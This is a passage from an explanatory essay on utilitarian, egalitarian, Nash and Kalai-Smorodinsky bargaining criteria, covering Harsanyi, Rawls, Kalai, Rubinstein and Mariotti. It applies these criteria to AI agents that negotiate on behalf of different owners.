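Harsanyi's other argument, which he published in 1955, needs no imaginary chooser. It starts from rankings of lotteries over outcomes. Each agent has a ranking, from better to worse for that agent, and there is also an overall ranking. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the premises, which for two agents amount to these:

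- Each agent's ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. Some function *u*ᵢ therefore assigns a number to every outcome so that agent *i* ranks lotteries by the expected value of *u*ᵢ.
- The overall ranking obeys the same axioms, so it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function *w*.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for both agents, it is at least as good overall. If it is also strictly better for one of them, it is strictly better overall.

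Therefore, *w* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + *c*, where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are positive weights and *c* is a constant that does not affect any comparison.

The proof for two agents is short. Suppose agent 1 has the same expected utility under two lotteries, and so does agent 2. By the third premise, the lotteries are equally good overall. A lottery's overall score therefore depends only on the two agents' expected utilities, so we can write it as *F*(*U*₁, *U*₂).

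Now take any two lotteries and mix them, playing one with probability *t* and the other with probability 1 − *t*. The agents' expected utilities in the mixture are weighted averages of those in the two lotteries. The overall score is an expected value too, so it is the same weighted average of the two scores. *F* must therefore change at a constant rate along every straight line, and the only functions that do so have the form *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + *c*. Finally, raising one agent's expected utility while holding the other's fixed must raise the score, so both weights are positive. (This last step assumes that the two utilities can vary independently, as they can in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where mixing in some chance of a mismatch makes this possible.)

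The result is impressive because none of the premises involves addition, but it leaves the weights open. Weighting an agent has the same effect as rescaling its payoffs, so someone who favours Stravinsky can accept every premise and give agent 2 more than twice the weight of agent 1. Greaves agrees that Harsanyi established only a weighted sum. Equal weights require a common scale for the agents' utilities and a further premise of impartiality.

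The theorem rules out the egalitarian criterion, whatever the weights. In the symmetric bargaining problem, with payoffs (3,2) and (2,3), an egalitarian regards the two concerts as equally good but prefers a fair coin flip between them, since both agents then expect 2.5. This violates the second premise, which implies that a lottery between two equally good outcomes is neither better nor worse than either. An egalitarian could keep the second premise by looking at the smaller payoff after the coin has landed, but that violates the third premise. Both agents would prefer a coin flip between (4,1) and (1,4), which gives each an expected 2.5, to a certain (2,2), but this egalitarian would prefer (2,2) because the smaller payoff after the flip is always 1.

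The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise on these grounds in 1967, arguing that it can be better to give people a fair chance at a prize than to hand it to one of them. The objection is serious here because nearly everyone would recommend a coin toss in a symmetric bargaining problem. A utilitarian can answer that if fair chances matter to the agents' owners, the payoffs should include the value of those chances.

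### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

The utilities in the theorem are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, numbers that reproduce an agent's ranking of lotteries. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that the theorem does not show that these numbers measure welfare.

For example, suppose two people are each cautious enough to be indifferent between 4 units of welfare for certain and an even chance of 16 units or none. The square root of welfare represents this attitude, because √4 and half of √16 are both 2. Compare an outcome in which their welfare is (16,0) with one in which it is (9,4). The first has more total welfare, 16 to 13, but the second has the larger total of square roots, 5 to 4, so the theorem favours the second if both people have equal weight. Harsanyi may therefore have given an argument for prioritarianism, the view that a unit of welfare counts for more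 when it goes to someone worse off.

Harsanyi answers that people's choices under risk reveal how much things matter to them. If someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, he infers that $1,000 is worth at least a thousand times as much to them as $5. Greaves instead defends him by arguing that, before decision theory, nobody had settled what it means for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another. So Harsanyi had no definite quantity to mismeasure, and the dispute is about what to call his result.

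For someone choosing an equilibrium, which quantities are added matters more than whether adding them counts as utilitarianism. If the premises hold, the sum to maximise is the sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. The reward function of a reinforcement learning agent that maximises expected reward is such a utility for the agent by construction, but it may not be one for the agent's owner. For example, a designer who adds up parcels ignores that a delivery company that would go bankrupt after one bad week prefers 50 parcels for certain to an even chance of 100 or none.

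### Rawls's case for the worst-off

Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes an "original position" in which people behind a veil of ignorance choose the principles that will govern their society. They know general facts about human life but not their own talents, wealth or values. Rawls came to describe them as trustees, each acting for someone whose identity they don't know.

Rawls argued that people who did not know their own position in society would use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, a trustee who might represent either agent would compare the lowest payoff at B,B, which is 1, with the lowest at S,S, which is 2, and choose Stravinsky. Applied to social and economic inequalities, the rule leads to the difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least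 advantaged.

Rawls thought maximin was a sensible way to choose only in unusual situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists his three conditions for using it: the chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could not accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Rawls later said that the last two are the important ones. He also stressed that the parties make one permanent choice for their whole lives, so even people who enjoy gambling have reason to insure against losing the freedom to gamble.

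Rawls also argued from what he called the strains of commitment. The parties have to choose principles they could honestly uphold wherever they end up. People at the bottom of a society that maximises utility would have to accept their position willingly for the sake of others who are already better off, and he thought this was too much to ask.

These arguments support a guaranteed minimum more clearly than they support raising the minimum however much others lose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Rawls used the maximin argument mainly to defend basic liberties and fair opportunities, and maximin is not a rational strategy even in the original position if the alternatives already guarantee these things and a social minimum. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) separated maximin as a principle of distribution from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty,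 and gave reasons for the principle that do not rely on the rule. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, offers another such defence of the difference principle, based on whether particular people are better or worse off than they could have been, which Otsuka thinks both Rawls and the utilitarians neglect.

### Kalai's monotonicity argument

The economist Ehud Kalai found an argument for the egalitarian criterion that doesn't rely on a veil of ignorance. It concerns what happens when the agents' options improve. If the only concert is Stravinsky, every criterion selects (2,2). If the hall then adds a Bach concert, the agents can still do everything they could do before, but agent 2's payoff falls to 1 under the utilitarian criterion and to 1.5 under the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. It stays at 2 only under the egalitarian criterion.

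A criterion is monotonic if no agent ends up worse off when the agents gain options and keep all their old ones. This is attractive in practice because, under a criterion that isn't monotonic, agent 2's owner has a reason to keep the hall from adding the Bach concert, or to refuse a software upgrade that would help both agents if they shared the benefits.

*Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) showed that only proportional solutions satisfy monotonicity and some milder conditions. In these solutions, the agents' gains over the disagreement point always stand in the same ratio. If the criterion must also treat the agents symmetrically, the ratio is one to one. *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program* (Vartiainen, 2012) gives a short proof for the symmetric case. Let *x* be the largest gain that both agents can have at once. In a smaller problem where each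 agent can gain anything up to *x*, independently of the other, symmetry and Pareto-optimality make (*x*, *x*) the solution. The proof assumes that agents can always throw payoff away, so the original problem contains all of those options. By monotonicity, each agent must then gain at least *x* in the original problem too. Since *x* is the most that both can gain at once, the solution is again (*x*, *x*).

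*Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) extended the result to games in which groups of players can also cooperate separately.

Vartiainen thinks that monotonicity is too strong a requirement, because the resulting criterion depends on the units of the payoffs. Monotonicity can also impose a large loss on one agent for a small gain to the other. If the new Bach concert gives payoffs of (100,1.9), the egalitarian criterion still sends both agents to Stravinsky, where agent 2 gets 0.1 more than at Bach and agent 1 gets 98 less.

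### Leximin

The proof does not cover cases in which one agent can gain without the other losing, such as the tie between (2,2) and (2,5) under plain max-min. Leximin breaks this tie by comparing outcomes first by the payoff of the worst-off agent, then, if those are equal, by that of the second-worst-off, and so on. With three agents, it ranks (2,5,5) above (2,2,9), because the second-worst payoff is 5 rather than 2. Rawls favoured leximin for cases where plain max-min produces a tie.

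Leximin always selects a Pareto-optimal outcome, but it violates monotonicity, since adding an option can leave an agent worse off. If (1,5) is the only available agreement, leximin selects it. If (3,3) also becomes available, leximin switches to it, and agent 2's payoff falls from 5 to 3. Plain max-min avoids this problem only by giving no value to the 4 that agent 2 receives above agent 1's payoff in (1,5). Pareto optimality and monotonicity don't conflict in what *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity* (Carvalho, 2021) calls strictly comprehensive problems. In these, whenever one agent can gain without making the others worse off, all of them can gain together.

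Breaking ties also does nothing to soften the priority of the worst-off. Leximin prefers (2.01, 2.01, 2.01) to (2, 100, 100).

### Large losses for small gains

Maximising the total can leave one agent with almost nothing. It ranks (10, 0.1) above (5, 5), because 10.1 is more than 10. In a large group, gains of 0.01 each for a thousand agents add up to 10, which outweighs a loss of 9 for one agent.

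A utilitarian will say that such cases look worse than they are because we read the payoffs as money, which usually matters more to people who have less of it. If each person's utility is the square root of their money, giving one person $100 produces a total utility of 10, and giving two people $50 each produces about 14. Maximising the sum then favours equal division without any special concern for equality. This reply is right for cases like this one, but maximising the sum still gives less to an agent that is hard to help because it gets little benefit from resources.

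Harsanyi first criticises maximin as a rule for individual choices. In his example, someone in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, which they would have to fly to. The worst outcome of choosing the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires choosing the New York job, however small the risk of a crash. Maximin would also forbid ever crossing a street. Harsanyi argues that a person who follows maximin behind the veil of ignorance is acting as if they were nearly certain to be the worst-off member of society, and that nothing could justify that belief.

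Harsanyi then considers cases involving several people. Suppose resources can go either to teaching a gifted student higher mathematics or to training that would help a severely disabled person only slightly. If the payoffs to the student and the disabled person are (20,1) under the first option and (10,1.1) under the second, maximin favours the second. Harsanyi finds this unacceptable, and points out that maximin would still favour the training if the student's loss were larger.

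Another of Harsanyi's examples is less convincing. A doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer even if treated. Harsanyi says that the difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient. But whoever goes untreated will die. If we count remaining years of life, the smallest number is zero whichever patient is treated, and leximin then favours the patient who would live longer.

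Rawls accepted such priorities on moral grounds. He thought that denying something to one person because another would benefit more treats the first person merely as a means. Harsanyi replied that the first person had no prior right to the resources, and that sacrificing one person's vital need to meet another's trivial one would be a worse case of the same wrong.

Rawls also answered that maximin "is a macro not a micro principle", so it does not apply to a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense", since a health service faces the same choice for hundreds of thousands of patients, and asked at what number of people the principles of morality should change. He is right that the number of people alone can't matter. But Rawls's conditions for maximin concern the kind of choice, not how many people it affects. Maximin applies when a choice settles someone's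 prospects for life and nobody could accept the worst result. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with two gambles, one paying 0 or *n* and the other paying 1/*n* or 1. If *n* is 100, choosing the second looks absurd, but it is sensible if you will die without at least 0.01.

### Penalising inequality

Max-min differs from minimising the difference between payoffs, though the two are easily confused. Given a choice between (5,3) and (2,2), max-min selects (5,3), because the worse-off agent gets 3 rather than 2. Minimising the difference selects (2,2), which is worse for both agents. Philosophers call this levelling down. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, a rule based only on the difference would rate a mismatch, with payoffs of (0,0), as highly as S,S. Rawls excluded the desire to reduce differences from the original position by assuming that the parties feel no envy, meaning that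 they care how much they have and not how it compares with what others have.

A simple formula shows how the two ideas are related. Score each outcome by the sum of the two payoffs minus *c* times the difference between them. This equals

(1 − *c*) × larger payoff + (1 + *c*) × smaller payoff.

Suppose an outcome's score is the sum of two agents' payoffs minus *c* times the difference between them. At *c* = 0, maximising the score is the utilitarian criterion. At *c* = 1, the larger payoff no longer affects the score, so maximising it is the same as maximising the smaller payoff (max-min). Above 1, the larger payoff has a negative weight, so the score rises when the better-off agent loses something and nobody gains. In the choice between (5,3) and (2,2), the scores are 8 − 2*c* and 4, so any *c* above 2 selects the outcome that is worse for both agents. A designer who adds an inequality penalty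 of this kind to a reward function should therefore keep *c* at or below 1.

Values of *c* between 0 and 1 count both agents but give more weight to the worse-off one. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak argues for such a position, which she calls relative prioritarianism. She keeps Harsanyi's framework but uses a newer decision theory in which a rational person may give extra weight to bad outcomes. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, B,B scores 5 − 3*c* and S,S scores 4, so the choice switches from Bach to Stravinsky at *c* = 1/3. That is a fairly small penalty, and the designer can't determine from the formula whether it is too small.

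### Agents acting for different owners

Harsanyi and Rawls were arguing about the institutions of a whole society, so their arguments apply only in part to two agents negotiating a delivery slot for their owners.

Repeated play with randomly assigned roles turns Harsanyi's hypothetical equal chance of being in either position into a real one. Suppose two agents play asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky 100 times, and a fair coin decides each time which of them has the role of agent 1. Each agent expects a total of 250 if they follow the utilitarian rule and always choose B,B, compared with a certain 200 if they always choose S,S. Under the utilitarian rule, each agent's chance of ending up below 200 is less than one in 2,000, so both owners should prefer that rule. But in a single game, it leaves each agent with an even chance of getting 1 instead of 2.

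The averaging works only if the roles alternate. If one agent is always agent 2, it gets 100 from the utilitarian rule and 200 from the egalitarian one, and more rounds widen the gap. Compensation can solve this if the payoffs are in money. Agent 1 can take its 4 at B,B and pay 1.5 to agent 2, which leaves each with 2.5. Both then do better than at S,S, so someone who cares only about the worst-off will also choose Bach.

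The case for a floor is much stronger when the stakes are high and the agents meet only once. Suppose agent 2's owner will go bankrupt with anything less than 1.5. A fair coin gives agent 2 1.5 on average, but it bankrupts the owner half the time. Only S,S avoids this risk. An owner who plays once needs a floor on the actual payoff, because a floor on expected payoffs protects only owners who play often enough for the results to average out.

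Rawls's concern for the worst-off is also hard to apply to payoffs in a single game, because the worst-off agent need not represent the worst-off person. If a billionaire's agent stands to gain 1 and a poor tenant's agent stands to gain 2, max-min favours the billionaire. The agents' owners also don't usually face a permanent choice, since they can renegotiate, replace the agent or stop dealing with the other side. The strains of commitment still apply to a lesser degree, because an owner whose agent keeps getting the worst of every deal is likely to withdraw it. But this supports only giving each side enough to stay, which is less than max-min requires.

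Gabriel argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that AI increasingly shapes the basic institutions of society, and that where it does, Rawls's egalitarian norms apply to it, with particular attention to the worst-off. This argument is more plausible for agents that together determine who gets housing or credit than for two agents that briefly share a road.

### What people choose behind a veil

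Several researchers have tested what people choose when they don't know their own position. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, asked small groups to discuss principles for distributing income and try to agree unanimously on one, without knowing which income each person would receive. Rawls's theory predicts that they would all agree on the difference principle. The groups did reach agreement, but they overwhelmingly favoured maximising average income subject to a floor that nobody's income could fall below.

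Later experiments also give little support to the difference principle. In a review, Teng, Yang and Wang report that 13.7% of subjects followed it in a 2010 experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch, and 9% in a 2005 experiment by Traub and colleagues.

A floor is a sensible compromise, but designers can still disagree about how high to set it. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky with a shared signal, a floor of 1 on expected payoffs leads to B,B, a floor of 1.5 leads to the fair coin, and a floor of 2 leads to S,S. Two designers could both adopt the principle that most of the groups chose, set different floors, and build agents that fail to coordinate.

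*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 2,508 people answered a similar question about AI. Participants played or read about a harvesting game in which some members of a group had better positions than others. They chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help the group, either giving priority to the worst-off or maximising the group's total harvest. Some participants knew their own position and others did not, and they had a financial reason to take the choice seriously.

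Participants behind the veil of ignorance, who did not know their own position, told the assistant to prioritise the worst-off more often than those who knew theirs. Their attitudes to risk did not adequately explain this, which counts against the idea that they were only protecting themselves in case they turned out to be worst-off. They also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choices, and were more likely to stand by those choices after learning their position.

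These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Frohlich and colleagues offered a compromise between the total and the minimum, and most groups took it. With only two principles to choose from, someone who wanted a decent minimum would have good reason to choose priority for the worst-off, even if they would reject it when it left everyone else much worse off. The participants were also choosing for one assistant that served the whole group, not for their own agent, which would have to deal with other people's agents. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers caution that they studied a single harvesting scenario and that the results might change with other uses of AI or in other cultures.

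## Arguments for Nash bargaining and for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are attractive for agents whose reward scales are arbitrary because, unlike the utilitarian and egalitarian criteria, they don't require comparing one agent's payoff with another's. The case for each solution rests on a short list of axioms (conditions that an acceptable criterion should meet) and a proof that only that solution meets them all, and the two lists differ in one axiom.

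### Nash's axioms

Let *S* be the set of payoff pairs that two agents can reach together, including by lottery. Measure payoffs from the disagreement point, so that failing to agree gives (0,0), and suppose that both agents can gain something. A criterion *f* picks one pair, *f*(*S*) = (*f*₁(*S*), *f*₂(*S*)), from every such set. Nash's theorem uses four axioms:

- **Pareto-optimality.** If *S* contains a pair *y*, different from *x*, with *y*₁ ≥ *x*₁ and *y*₂ ≥ *x*₂, then *f*(*S*) is not *x*. The agents never settle on an outcome when another would be better for one of them and no worse for the other.
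- **Symmetry.** If *S* contains (*b*, *a*) whenever it contains (*a*, *b*), then *f*₁(*S*) = *f*₂(*S*). When nothing distinguishes the agents' positions, they get the same.
- **Independence of payoff units.** If multiplying agent 1's payoffs by *k*₁ > 0 and agent 2's by *k*₂ > 0 turns *S* into *T*, then *f*(*T*) = (*k*₁*f*₁(*S*), *k*₂*f*₂(*S*)). The agents choose the same outcome in the new units.
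- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If *T* contains all of *S*, and *f*(*T*) lies in *S*, then *f*(*S*) = *f*(*T*). Removing options that the agents would not have chosen anyway changes nothing.

Nash stated the first axiom in a weaker form, which excludes an outcome only if another is better for both agents. This form is enough for his proof. He did not list independence of payoff units as an assumption, because it follows from his view that a utility function has no natural scale.

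### Why only the product works

Maximizing the product of gains satisfies all four axioms. As long as both agents gain something, an outcome that is better for one and no worse for the other has a larger product. Changing the units multiplies every product by the same number, so the largest stays the largest. It also stays the largest when other options are removed. For symmetry, suppose (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *a*) are both available and *a* and *b* differ. A fair coin flip between them gives each agent an expected gain of (*a* + *b*)/2, and the product of these gains is larger than *ab*, so the best pair must be an equal one. Two different pairs can't tie for the largest product, because a coin flip between them would have a larger product than either.

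Nash's proof that no other criterion satisfies the axioms has four steps.

1. **Rescale.** Let *n* be the pair with the largest product. Divide agent 1's payoffs by *n*₁ and agent 2's by *n*₂. Now *n* sits at (1,1), and no available pair has a product above 1.
2. **Separate with a line.** No available pair lies above the line *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 2. Suppose some pair *y* did. The agents could then play *y* with a small probability ε and (1,1) otherwise, and the product of their expected payoffs would be 1 + ε(*y*₁ + *y*₂ − 2) + ε²(*y*₁ − 1)(*y*₂ − 1). For small enough ε, the middle term outweighs the last one, so the product exceeds 1, which step 1 ruled out.
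3. **Apply symmetry.** Draw a large square that encloses all the available pairs, has one side on the line, and stays the same when the agents swap places. If everything in the square were available, symmetry would require equal payoffs, and Pareto-optimality would require the largest equal payoffs, which are (1,1).
4. **Shrink the set.** Remove everything from the square that was not available in the first place. The pair (1,1) is still there, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the agents still choose it. Undoing the rescaling turns (1,1) back into *n*.

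In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, a fair coin toss between B,B and S,S gives the largest product of payoffs, with expected payoffs of (3, 1.5). Dividing the players' payoffs by 3 and 1.5 respectively turns B,B into (4/3, 2/3) and S,S into (2/3, 4/3). The two outcomes are now mirror images, so the argument is complete at step 3. Anyone who accepts the first three axioms should therefore toss a coin in this game, whether or not they accept independence of irrelevant alternatives.

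### Irrelevant alternatives

Most critics of the Nash solution object to the last axiom. Nash defended it by imagining two people who agree on which bargain in a large set is fair. They should be willing to promise in advance not to pursue certain other bargains, as long as the fair one stays available. The promise doesn't rule out anything they would have chosen, so it shouldn't change what they think is fair.

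But suppose two agents can divide 20 units in any way, and settle on (10,10). A new regulation then forbids agent 2 to receive more than 10. The axiom requires them to stay at (10,10), where agent 2 now gets its best possible payoff and agent 1 gets only half of its own. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, they would move to (13.3, 6.7), where each gets two thirds of its best payoff. It's not obvious which division is fairer, because agent 2 can reasonably object that the regulation took away only outcomes it was never going to get. Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, thinks the axiom may be a sound requirement of rationality for one person's choices, but finds it hard to see as a compelling requirement of fair arbitration.

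One argument against the Nash solution is that it can leave an agent worse off when the available options improve. Suppose the agents of two delivery companies share a loading bay. Giving the bay to agent 1 yields (20,0), giving it to agent 2 yields (0,20), and a shared timetable yields (15,15), which is the Nash solution. Someone then devises another timetable that yields (20,14). Whatever payoff agent 1 asks for, agent 2 can now get at least as much as before. For example, if agent 1 asks for 15, a lottery between (20,14) and (0,20) gives agent 2 15.5 instead of 15. Yet the Nash solution moves to (20,14), because the product of the payoffs rises from 225 to 280, and agent 2's payoff falls from 15 to 14.

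A supporter of the Nash solution can argue that the other agent's gain of a third outweighs agent 2's loss of a fifteenth, but agent 2's owner would again have a reason to block the improvement.

### Individual monotonicity

Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's other axioms and replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with individual monotonicity. Let *g*(*x*) be the most that agent 2 can get when agent 1 gets *x*. Individual monotonicity requires that if agent 1's best possible payoff stays the same and *g*(*x*) does not fall for any *x*, agent 2 does not end up with less. The same holds with the agents swapped. At the loading bay, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves from (15,15) to about (15.4, 15.4), so both agents benefit from the new timetable.

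Kalai's later monotonicity axiom is stronger than individual monotonicity because it applies even when an agent's best possible payoff changes. Individual monotonicity allows agent 2 to lose when the hall adds a Bach concert, since the concert raises agent 1's best payoff from 2 to 4.

The uniqueness proof resembles Nash's, but it adds options to a smaller problem instead of removing them from a larger one. Rescale the payoffs so that each agent's best payoff is 1, and let (*x*, *x*) be the largest equal pair the agents can reach. Assume that agents can throw payoff away, so that (1,0) and (0,1) are available. Consider a smaller problem containing only (1,0), (0,1), (*x*, *x*) and whatever the agents can reach from these by lotteries or by throwing payoff away. This problem is symmetric, so the agents choose (*x*, *x*). Restoring the other options leaves both best payoffs at 1, so by monotonicity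 neither agent can get less than *x*.

Neither agent can get more than *x* while the other gets *x*. If *x* is 1, both already have their best payoffs. Otherwise, if agent 2 could get more than *x* while agent 1 gets *x*, adding a small chance of (1,0) would give both agents more than *x*, which contradicts the choice of (*x*, *x*) as the largest equal pair. The solution is therefore (*x*, *x*), where both agents get the same fraction of their best payoffs.

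### Three or more agents

With three agents, that last step fails. Suppose agent 1 likes only Bach, agent 2 likes only Stravinsky, and agent 3 likes both equally, so that the concerts yield (1,0,1) and (0,1,1). Agent 3 gets 1 from any lottery between the concerts, while the other two have to share 1 between them. All three get the same fraction of their best payoffs only if they stay at home. If agents can discard payoff, the solution improves to (½, ½, ½), but agent 3 gives up half its payoff without benefiting anyone. Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, accordingly define the solution for many agents so that no other outcome is better for everyone, a weaker condition than Pareto-optimality.

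The economist Alvin Roth showed in 1979 that with three or more agents, no criterion can satisfy Pareto-optimality, symmetry and individual monotonicity together. In the concert example, when only Bach and Stravinsky are on offer, every Pareto-optimal outcome gives agent 3 a payoff of 1. Adding a jazz concert that yields (1,1,0) makes the problem symmetric, so a Pareto-optimal, symmetric criterion has to give each agent 2/3. Agent 3 loses a third of its payoff, which violates individual monotonicity because the agents have only gained options and nobody's best payoff has changed.

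*Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) restores Pareto-optimality by limiting the monotonicity axiom to certain comparable problems. Its solution applies leximin to the agents' fractions, which gives (½, ½, 1) in the two-concert example. The Nash solution gives the same answer with its axioms unchanged, since they and the proof extend to any number of agents.

### Alternating offers

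Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of haggling gives an argument for the Nash solution that doesn't depend on these axioms. Two agents want to divide one unit. Agent 1 proposes a division, and agent 2 accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, agent 2 makes the next proposal, and they alternate until someone accepts. Each round of delay multiplies the value of an agreement by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 for patient agents.

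Any division can be a Nash equilibrium of this game if each agent insists on it and refuses anything less. But an agent offered slightly less would lose more by waiting than by accepting, so its refusal is not credible. Rubinstein therefore considered only subgame-perfect equilibria, in which every agent would be willing to carry out its plan in any situation that could arise, and found that the game has exactly one.

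Let *x* be the proposer's share. A responder who refuses will be the proposer in the next round and get *x* then, which is worth δ*x* now. The proposer therefore offers δ*x* and keeps the rest:

*x* = 1 − δ*x*, so *x* = 1/(1 + δ).

Garrido-Merchán gives the proposer's share as 2/3 at δ = 0.5, 0.526 at δ = 0.9 and 0.5025 at δ = 0.99. As δ approaches 1, the advantage of going first disappears and the division approaches an equal split, which is the Nash solution.

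The result also holds when the agents' possible payoffs are not simply shares of one unit. Let agent 1's proposal yield the payoffs (*A*₁, *A*₂) and agent 2's yield (*B*₁, *B*₂). Each agent offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless, so *A*₂ = δ*B*₂ and *B*₁ = δ*A*₁. It follows that

*A*₁*A*₂ = *A*₁ × δ*B*₂ = *B*₁*B*₂.

The two proposals are always different Pareto-optimal outcomes with the same product of gains, so they lie on either side of the outcome with the largest product, which is the Nash solution. As δ approaches 1, the proposals converge, so both approach the Nash solution. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky with δ = 0.9, agent 1 proposes a lottery with a 58% chance of Bach, and agent 2 proposes one with a 42% chance. At δ = 0.99, the chances are 50.8% and 49.2%.

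When the agents are not equally patient, the split tilts towards the more patient one. Let *x* be agent 1's share when it proposes, and *y* agent 2's share when it proposes. Then 1 − *x* = δ₂*y* and 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*, which gives

*x* = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

With δ₁ = 0.99 and δ₂ = 0.98, agent 1 gets 67% if it proposes first and 66% if agent 2 does. More generally, suppose the agents lose value from waiting at rates *r*₁ and *r*₂. As the time between offers shrinks, agent 1's share approaches *r*₂/(*r*₁ + *r*₂), so an agent that loses value twice as fast as the other gets one third.

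These tilted divisions maximise a weighted product, *u*₁^α × *u*₂^(1−α), where α is agent 1's limiting share. Qin, Shi and Tan (2015), in *Nash bargaining for log-convex problems*, explain that dropping the symmetry axiom leaves these weighted products, and that economists usually interpret the weights as bargaining power.

The model's support for the Nash solution depends on details of the negotiation. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares agents who dislike delay with agents who fear that the talks will collapse. Both kinds approach a Nash solution, but with different utilities and disagreement points. For agents who dislike delay, the disagreement point is what they get while they are still negotiating.

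The prediction is also not always unique. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* considers agents that keep playing a game for as long as they disagree. If they are patient, there can be many equilibria, including some with long and wasteful delays. Two agents negotiating over a road they already share are in this position.

Having a smallest unit of money causes a similar problem. If agents pay in whole cents and exchange offers within milliseconds, waiting one more round costs less than a cent, so an agent can credibly hold out for another cent. Any division can then be an equilibrium. Automated traders may well pay in whole cents and exchange offers this quickly.

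### Bargaining power and fairness

Patience, a taste for risk, a good fallback and a damaging threat can all increase an agent's share under the Nash solution, but none is an obvious reason to deserve more. Rawls wrote that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. On this view, the Nash solution is a prediction of what rational bargainers will do, not a standard of fairness.

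Both solutions can give an agent less because it is risk-averse. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents divide one unit of money. Agent 1's utility equals its share, while agent 2 is risk-averse and its utility is the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives agent 1 two thirds of the money. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it about 62%, which is a smaller disadvantage for agent 2. This is believable as a prediction, since someone who is afraid of ending up with nothing will settle for less. But people are often cautious because they are poor, and a mediator who gave them less for being cautious would be acting perversely.

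Nash's text can be read as an account of rational bargaining or of fairness. He based the symmetry axiom on equal bargaining skill and described the solution as what rational people should expect to gain, but he also called the outcomes fair bargains. Mariotti quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who thinks that people misunderstand Nash when they read the axioms as criteria for fair arbitration. Mariotti agrees about the axioms, but argues on other grounds that the solution is fair.

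Mariotti's argument for the Nash solution uses a test he calls the Suppes-Sen principle, which utilitarians and egalitarians can both accept. An outcome fails if swapping the agents' payoffs in some other available outcome gives both agents more. This test ruled out (1,11) when (15,10) was available, because swapping gives (10,15). Mariotti proves that the Nash solution is the only criterion that does not depend on payoff units and never selects an outcome that fails the test.

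The Nash solution passes because swapping payoffs doesn't change their product. If an outcome with its payoffs swapped were better for both agents than the Nash solution, that outcome would already have had a larger product. Any other criterion whose choice doesn't depend on the units of payoff fails in some choice of units. Suppose such a criterion selects S,S in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. If we multiply agent 2's payoffs by 1.4, it must still select S,S, which then yields (2, 2.8). But the fair coin then yields (3, 2.1), and swapping these payoffs gives (2.1, 3), which is better for both agents.

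The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also fails the test. Multiplying the payoffs in Mariotti's example by eight gives a problem with corners at (0,8), (5,8) and (9,0). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is about (6.2, 5.5), but (5.8, 6.4) is also available, and swapping its payoffs gives (6.4, 5.8), which is better for both players.

Mariotti imagines an arbitrator who thinks welfare comparisons are meaningful but cannot make them. If the arbitrator uses the Nash solution, the choice will satisfy the principle whatever the right exchange rate between the agents' utilities turns out to be. This is a good reason to use the Nash product when nothing is known about the exchange rate. It is a weaker reason when something is known, because the proof may need units that the arbitrator could have dismissed as absurd.

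The product also has the practical merit of lying between the total and the minimum. All three belong to a family of welfare functions that maximise

(*u*₁^(1−ρ) + *u*₂^(1−ρ))/(1 − ρ),

where ρ sets how much priority goes to the worse-off agent. At ρ = 0 this is the sum of payoffs. As ρ approaches 1, maximising it becomes equivalent to maximising the product, and as ρ grows without limit, only the smaller payoff matters. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the choice is B,B up to ρ = 1/2, the fair coin at ρ = 1, a 24% chance of Bach at ρ = 2, and something ever closer to S,S after that.

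The product therefore avoids the worst results of both extremes. Unlike the total, it ranks (5, 5) above (10, 0.1), and unlike the minimum, it ranks (100, 1.9) above (2, 2). Within this family, only the product gives a ranking that doesn't depend on the units used for each agent's payoffs.

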